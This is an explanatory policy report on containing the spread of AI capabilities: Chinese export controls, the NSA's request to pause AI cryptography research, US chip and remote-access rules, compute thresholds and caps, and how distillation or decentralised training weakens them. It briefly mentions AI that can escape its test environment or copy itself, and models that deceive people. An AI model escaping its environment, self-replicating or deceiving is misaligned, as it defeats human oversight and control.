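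On 16 October, China proposed broader controls in a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted exports. Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban some of these exports completely, including AI that is very good at writing malicious code, escaping from its test environment or copying itself. Frontier models would need an export licence covering weights, source code, architecture designs and training methods.

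ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out the three tests for a frontier model, which needs to meet only one: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for performance, usage or a similar measure. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the compute threshold, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold, though a developer could avoid it by making its model slightly smaller. The top-ten test depends on whose ranking officials choose.

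China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public, so they wouldn't restrict Kimi K3. ChinaTalk points out that this exemption also gives developers a reason to publish their next models before the rules become final. That would spread knowledge faster in the short run. The commerce ministry has promised automatic licences for later open-source releases, which would need only registration, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

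If those licences remain automatic, the rules will add little more than paperwork. Refusing them could have a large effect, because a few Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. In early December 2026 the best American open-weight model was about 12 weeks further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one, so an end to Chinese releases would at first set foreign users back by roughly that much. The loss would probably grow if American developers had been learning from Chinese ones. Chinese companies would be hurt too, since openness won them much of their foreign business.

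The controls also cover changes of ownership. Manus, a Chinese start-up, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the Chinese government still had the deal reversed. Under the draft, a similar sale would need an export licence.

While the draft is under discussion, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. According to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), this applies even to exports already under way.

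### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 American officials tried to limit the search for new knowledge as well as its spread. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The US National Security Agency (NSA) asked them to pause such research except in small teams that coordinate with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Google also received the request, and it isn't known which companies agreed, according to *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, a Turkish report of an Axios story.

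OpenAI and Anthropic had restricted access to the findings, and said in a joint statement on 5 December that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not announce a pause, and pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding similar things.

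The companies and the NSA thus seem to agree on keeping the methods secret but disagree about whether to keep looking for weaknesses. One argument for a pause is that every new weakness is another secret that could leak. Announcing one also tells others that there is something to find. The technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, publicly confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid". An argument against a pause is that defenders are better off knowing about a weakness first if others will find it anyway.

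Recent events support Goldwasser. Two competing companies found weaknesses separately. In July, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a serious flaw in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Leiden University (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later that week. The cryptographer Léo Ducas told the university that the last step is often easier when you know where you want to go, so Anthropic's announcement may have helped.

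None of this shows that a developer with a weaker model could do the same. If all the leading companies paused, the world might gain some months before followers caught up, but it would gain much less time if one of those companies continued.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes discoveries harder to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can test a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code for a few hours. But Claude also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and results like that need expert review. Even a computer-checked proof can prove the wrong statement.

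Outside review proved useful in November, when rumours spread that AI had broken modern encryption. Anthropic had privately shared a new result with several cryptographers before publishing it. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reports that a group of respected cryptographers then judged that the attack would take more computation than known attacks, and found no practical break in current standards. The public has to trust the companies and the agencies about the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding.

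Secrecy also hinders safety research. A researcher who wants to know why a model deceives people needs to know how its developer trained it. Strict compartments would keep that information from many of the developer's own staff, and outsiders already have little of it. Aschenbrenner argues that secrecy helps safety, because a lead of one or two years would give the leader time to make its systems safe, while a lead of a month or two would mean a reckless race. But this works only if the leader spends the time on safety, and secrecy makes that hard for anyone else to check.

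Secrecy also gives power to the people who know the secret. Someone who knows which encryption is weak may one day be able to read other people's messages. The NSA has mixed motives because it both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. RAND's second level of security includes protection for whistleblowers, but the higher levels add monitoring of staff and review of what they publish, which would make it harder for them to warn the public.

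### Using the delay

Since secrets rarely last, companies and governments can also use the time before an ability becomes common to reduce the harm it could do. One way is to release a model in stages. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

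Another option is to give defenders early access. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing with partners including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and later expanded it to around 200 organisations. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026) reports that the project uncovered more than 10,000 serious security flaws within weeks. Finding a flaw protects users only once someone has written a fix and they have installed it.

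The delay before AI abilities spread may be short. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In mid-2026, open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier models in hacking ability. If that gap holds, abilities that OpenAI gave to testers in September could be available in free, downloadable models by spring 2027.

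Staged release and early access have an advantage over the other measures because they require secrecy only until the repairs are finished. But the developer chooses who gets early access, and is more likely to choose a large software company than a small hospital. Delays also hold back legitimate users, such as independent security researchers.

### Are months enough to replace encryption?

The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found are a demanding test of this approach. The US standards agency, NIST, finalised three "post-quantum" replacement standards in 2024, and the new weaknesses don't affect them. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to take several years to move their own systems to these standards, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Most large organisations are moving more slowly. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears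 mount* reports that American and British officials are aiming for the start of 2031.

A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows what the difference means. Data is at risk if

x + y > z

where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the organisation will go on using the old encryption, and z is how many years it will take an attacker to break it. Nobody outside the companies and agencies knows z. The table assumes one year for illustration.

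| Data | x | y | x + y | At risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time login code, upgrade finished by mid-2027 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |
| One-time login code, upgrade finished at the start of 2031 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Yes, for three years |
| Medical record, upgrade finished by mid-2027 | 20 | 0.6 | 20.6 | Yes, if someone has recorded it |

The medical record is at risk because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. Upgrading the encryption can't protect data already copied, but upgrading sooner reduces how much attackers can collect. If z is ten years, both login codes are safe, but the medical record still isn't.

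HAWK was much easier to deal with because it was still only a candidate, so no system in use had to change. Its developers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's announcement. Testing new encryption with the strongest models before anyone adopts it therefore takes far less work than replacing it afterwards.

A rich company with expert staff should be able to complete an upgrade in a few months, but most other organisations would need longer. Even rich companies can move this fast only because NIST began looking for replacements in 2016, when the expected threat was quantum computers, not AI.

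## Which controls on compute still work?

Because methods are hard to contain, governments have also tried to control AI through its hardware, with three aims. Controls on compute work fairly well for monitoring what the leading developers are building and can delay rival countries for a limited time, but they do little to keep existing abilities from spreading.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

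*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for governing compute. It compares four inputs to AI (compute, data, algorithms and talent) on four properties that make control practical. Compute rates high on all four properties, and no other input rates high on any of them.

| Property of compute | Reason | Measures that depend on it |
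|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power | Reporting duties for large clusters, a registry of chips |
| Excludable | Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user | Export licences, checks on cloud customers |
| Countable | Chips have measurable speeds, and a training run has a total in FLOP | Compute thresholds and caps |
| Made by few suppliers | TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, on machines that only ASML sells | Controls on chip factories and their equipment |

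Experience since 2024 supports this argument only in part. Although data centres are hard to hide, crates of chips are easy to smuggle. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Such a wide range means investigators lose track of many chips after the sale.

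Developers can easily count the compute they use for training, but outsiders struggle to estimate it. The outside estimate for GPT-4.5, for example, may be many times too high. Rules based on a compute threshold therefore need to require developers to report their training compute. The supply of the best chips is still concentrated, but Meituan has trained a very large model on Chinese chips.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that monitoring data centres can expose private or commercial information, that licences can entrench the largest companies, and that export controls encourage other countries to build their own supply chains. Because of these risks, they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, so their approach can't cover specialised models that need very little compute but could still be dangerous.

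### What American export controls cover now

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, and the default was normally to refuse a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) relaxed this for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, now decides case by case. Exporters must show that the sales won't delay American orders. For each type of chip, they may send China at most half as many as they ship to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

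This was a large concession on paper. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that argued against it, calculated that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, a chip Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China in limited quantities. But although Nvidia holds some licences, it has stopped shipping H200s to China, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The Chinese government, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips, had also withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong.

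Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy, even in data centres inside the United States, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) explained in May. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. Centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

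A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Press reports usually round the limit of 760 H100s to 750. At the chip speed used earlier, 760 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four months, but a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take them 52 years. The limit therefore affects any serious attempt at the frontier, but a patient developer could still train a model like those of late 2024.

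The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing that the government never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the repeal ends a planned control on the weights of closed models. The new rule therefore concentrates on chips, which are rival goods, and drops a restriction on weights, which many users can copy and use at once.

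Much depends on "know your customer" checks, which banks have long used against money laundering. An exporter must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers and whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls those customers. If the data centre won't answer, officials will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. The duty continues after the sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed can need a new authorisation if the data centre later rents them to different customers.

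Checking who a customer is doesn't reveal what the customer is computing. The rule exempts compute that serves only commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69% of its revenue from one short-video company, probably TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Officials would have to establish that that company's chips there only rank videos and never train a language model.

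The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. Congress hasn't passed that bill.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The November rule is too new to have affected any released model. Earlier controls are also hard to judge, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would have been without them. Chinese laboratories also got around the controls. ChinaTalk cites an analysis that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled the chips, so those models aren't evidence that Chinese developers do well without American chips.

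China rents a substantial share of its compute, though estimates vary. ChinaTalk puts the rented share at about a fifth of China's total compute and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate of nearly a quarter, with smuggled chips providing another fifth.

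Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has already told analysts that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model. Alibaba said it might scale back its data-centre plans. Both companies want the rule relaxed, so they have a reason to complain, but listed companies are reluctant to tell investors about product delays. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are more exposed, because they may have to rent scarce chips from Tencent, Alibaba and other competitors.

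ChinaTalk modelled how long the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of frontier compute. Each tenth of the rented supply that the rule stops would add slightly more than a month to the delay at the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay them by five or six months. The greatest uncertainty is enforcement. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it, and critics accuse Commerce of stalling earlier action against smuggling.

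Opponents of the controls reply that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations published by Chinese laboratories. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan likewise listed limited access to compute and capital among the reasons for China's focus on efficiency. This is plausible, since DeepSeek trained V3 on chips with slow connections and had good reason to design its software around them.

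Efficient methods don't remove the advantage of having more chips, because they would achieve even more on larger clusters, and American companies can use the published ones too. A shortage of chips may well have improved Chinese research while still leaving Chinese models worse than they would have been with more chips.

Chinese-made chips are a more serious problem for the controls. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. The bank UBS expects domestic manufacturers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That share also rises when imports fall, so the forecast is weaker evidence of growing production than it may seem. If Chinese factories make 40 chips and importers bring in 60, ending the imports raises the domestic share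 to 100% even though the factories still make only 40 chips.

China's output of AI chips is still small. The Institute for Progress expected China to make only 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. It also expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027, but Huawei has since moved up a new training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Manufacturing is also a constraint. SMIC, China's main advanced chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and only a fifth of the HBM3 memory made by the Chinese company CXMT is usable.

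Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how controls and Chinese production might together affect the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2030. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies can rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, the United States enforces its limits on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
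|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls increase the American lead in either column. But if strict controls cause Chinese output to grow quickly, the right comparison is between the bottom-right and top-left cells, and the lead is 5:1 in both. In that case, strict controls would not change the lead in 2030, though Rhodium estimates that they would still raise it in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1.

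That doubling amounts to a delay of roughly three to four months if effective compute at the frontier grows 10- to 15-fold a year (log 2 / log 15 to log 2 / log 10 of a year). The delay would be useful if the United States used it for something that can be done in that time. It is much too short to settle a long competition, and distillation could shorten it further.

China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022, so the controls can't be the only cause of faster production. They do make the effort more urgent. A Chinese government adviser told The Straits Times that the new restrictions gave the country "a window period to grow ourselves".

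### Compute thresholds in law

Export controls limit who can get chips, while compute thresholds determine which developers have legal duties. The thresholds are based on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more likely to be dangerous.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Applies to | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties in force since August 2025 | Models presumed to carry "systemic risk" because their training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, protect the model, report incidents |
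| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
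| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Similar duties, plus independent audits |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has opened a portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is very little compared with what these companies spend on compute.

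At the chip speed and price used earlier, a final run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ about $139 million, so the thresholds exclude most universities and start-ups. They mainly give officials a short list of developers to question, based on a number that each developer can calculate before training starts, though that number does not measure danger directly. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's law as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it, so that later laws can be based on better information.

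This works well for watching the leading American developers. Better methods could let them train today's models with less compute, but they generally use the compute they save to build better models. A frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is above both thresholds.

Compute thresholds work less well for followers. Kimi K2.5, one of the best open-weight models of early 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below even the European threshold. The largest Chinese training run known in October, at about 2 × 10²⁵, exceeded the European threshold but was well below California's. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk based on other evidence, such as the model's abilities and number of users, but a purely numerical test doesn't allow this.

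### How a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose a worrying ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and better methods then cut the compute needed for it threefold every year. After three years, a developer would need

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A model with that ability would have been above California's threshold at the start. It falls below the European one after about 2.1 years.

The calculation assumes that methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute, which can raise or lower the result.

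Erosion could be slower because part of the measured progress, a gain of about 63% a year, came from training larger Transformers, which doesn't help someone reproduce an ability that a Transformer already has. If the threefold annual gain includes this effect, the remaining gain is 3 ÷ 1.63, or about 1.84-fold a year. Reproducing the ability would then take 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years and fall below the European threshold after 3.8 years.

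A new design could speed up the erosion. If it cut compute 27-fold for a model that used to need 10²⁴ FLOP, and its advantage grew 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, as the Transformer's did, the saving for an ability that used to need 10²⁶ FLOP would be 27 × 2.2², or about 131-fold.

The table adds the cost of chip time, assuming that the computation a dollar buys keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 each year. The ability initially cost $139 million.

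| Progress over three years | Compute needed (FLOP) | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year at every scale | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| Threefold a year, partly from larger runs | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | $6.7 million |
| New design that works best at large scale | 7.7 × 10²³ | $0.3 million |

The figures are rough, and the middle row combines results from different studies. But in every row, an ability that only a rich company could afford becomes affordable to thousands of organisations. A regulator who measured the new design only in small experiments would also underestimate how much the threshold had weakened.

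The European Commission and California both have procedures for reviewing their compute thresholds, but different aims require opposite changes. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so lawmakers who want to keep watching only those runs would have to raise a threshold of 10²⁶ to 1.25 × 10²⁸ after three years. They would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10²⁴ to keep covering models of the same ability. The two numbers differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so a law with both aims needs at least two tests, and the one for existing abilities should probably measure what a model can do.

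### Compute caps

A compute cap would forbid training runs above a certain size. No major government has adopted one. Sastry and colleagues describe a version built into the hardware, in which each chip could exchange data at high speed with only a limited number of others. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve a large run before the chips will carry it out.

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on training runs could slow frontier progress considerably. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and methods keep improving threefold, effective compute will rise 3,375-fold in three years. Under the cap, only the methods would improve, so effective compute would rise 27-fold, or possibly less because researchers couldn't test new methods in very large runs.

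The obstacle is getting every company and country to accept the cap, since any that obeyed it would lose ground to those that didn't. According to Rhodium, some supporters of slowing American development therefore also want tighter controls on China, because they believe the United States can slow down without losing ground only if China does too. But a Chinese government that sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back has little reason to agree to a joint limit.

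### How the controls cope with new techniques

Better methods are only one way of weakening these measures. Other techniques affect each of them differently.

| | Thresholds | Export controls | Cloud customer checks | Compute caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods | Miss old abilities, still cover the leaders | Delay shrinks for any fixed ability | Smaller rentals become enough | Allow more ability each year |
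| Distillation | Usually miss the teacher's compute | Don't stop the copying | Have to cover buyers of answers too | Let a student benefit from a larger teacher |
| Decentralised training | Apply, but the responsible developer may be unclear | Still limit the number of chips | Miss people who own their chips | Limits on connections between chips lose much of their effect |
| More compute for answers | Miss it | Still work | Work for large services | Miss it if they cover only training |
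| Chinese chips | Apply to models offered in the EU or California | Lose effect as output grows | Don't reach Chinese providers | Need China's agreement |

Distillation can give a model more ability than its own training compute would suggest, because it learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. California's threshold counts the compute used for a model's original training and any later fine-tuning, but has no provision for the compute used to train a separate teacher. Fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs takes too little compute to detect through any control on large clusters, although a company selling access to the teacher might notice the requests.

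Decentralised training is so far a bigger problem for hardware caps on connections between chips than for export controls. The caps only work if a large run needs fast links among all its chips. Low-communication training already works with slow links, and although it is less efficient, a determined developer might accept that. Export controls limit how many chips a country has, and spreading those chips over many sites doesn't increase their number.

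A model can become more capable after training by reasoning for longer, and a threshold based on training compute won't capture that change. But longer reasoning also takes more chip time, which makes export controls and customer checks more important. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write 100,000 tokens for a task. At the speed used earlier, 760 H100s could complete at most 1.3 million such tasks a day. The real number would be lower because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training. A company that wanted to serve a large country would need many more chips, however it had obtained the model.

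Customer checks can also provide useful information, even when they don't stop anyone. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that estimates of Chinese compute vary so widely that the United States needs information from cloud providers to know how its existing policies are working. Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA (2026) reports. On 30 November, Nvidia said it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips. Tracking hardware and customers doesn't depend on how much capability developers get from each FLOP, so better methods weaken it more slowly than they weaken a compute threshold. But tracking becomes less complete as Chinese factories make a larger share of the world's chips.

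### Why old abilities still spread

Delaying a rival country is a very different task from keeping an AI capability from everyone. Export controls can leave Chinese companies with fewer chips than American ones for years, which limits how many models they can train and how many customers they can serve. But a criminal group needs only one sufficiently capable model, which it doesn't have to train itself, and enough chips to run it.

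In the same example, a single server with eight H100s could complete up to 14,000 long tasks a day. The server's capacity is about a hundredth of the limit in the November rule, and universities and ordinary businesses use similar equipment. Lowering the limit to cover it would mean monitoring thousands of legitimate customers, which Sastry and colleagues advise against. Once an open-weight model has a dangerous ability, the group doesn't have to pay for the training.

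Controls can still postpone that moment if they slow the developers who publish the strongest open weights, most of whom are Chinese companies short of chips. If the November rule delayed their next models by three months, defenders everywhere would have three more months to fix software. That benefit would end when one of those companies, or an American one such as Meta, released the weights.
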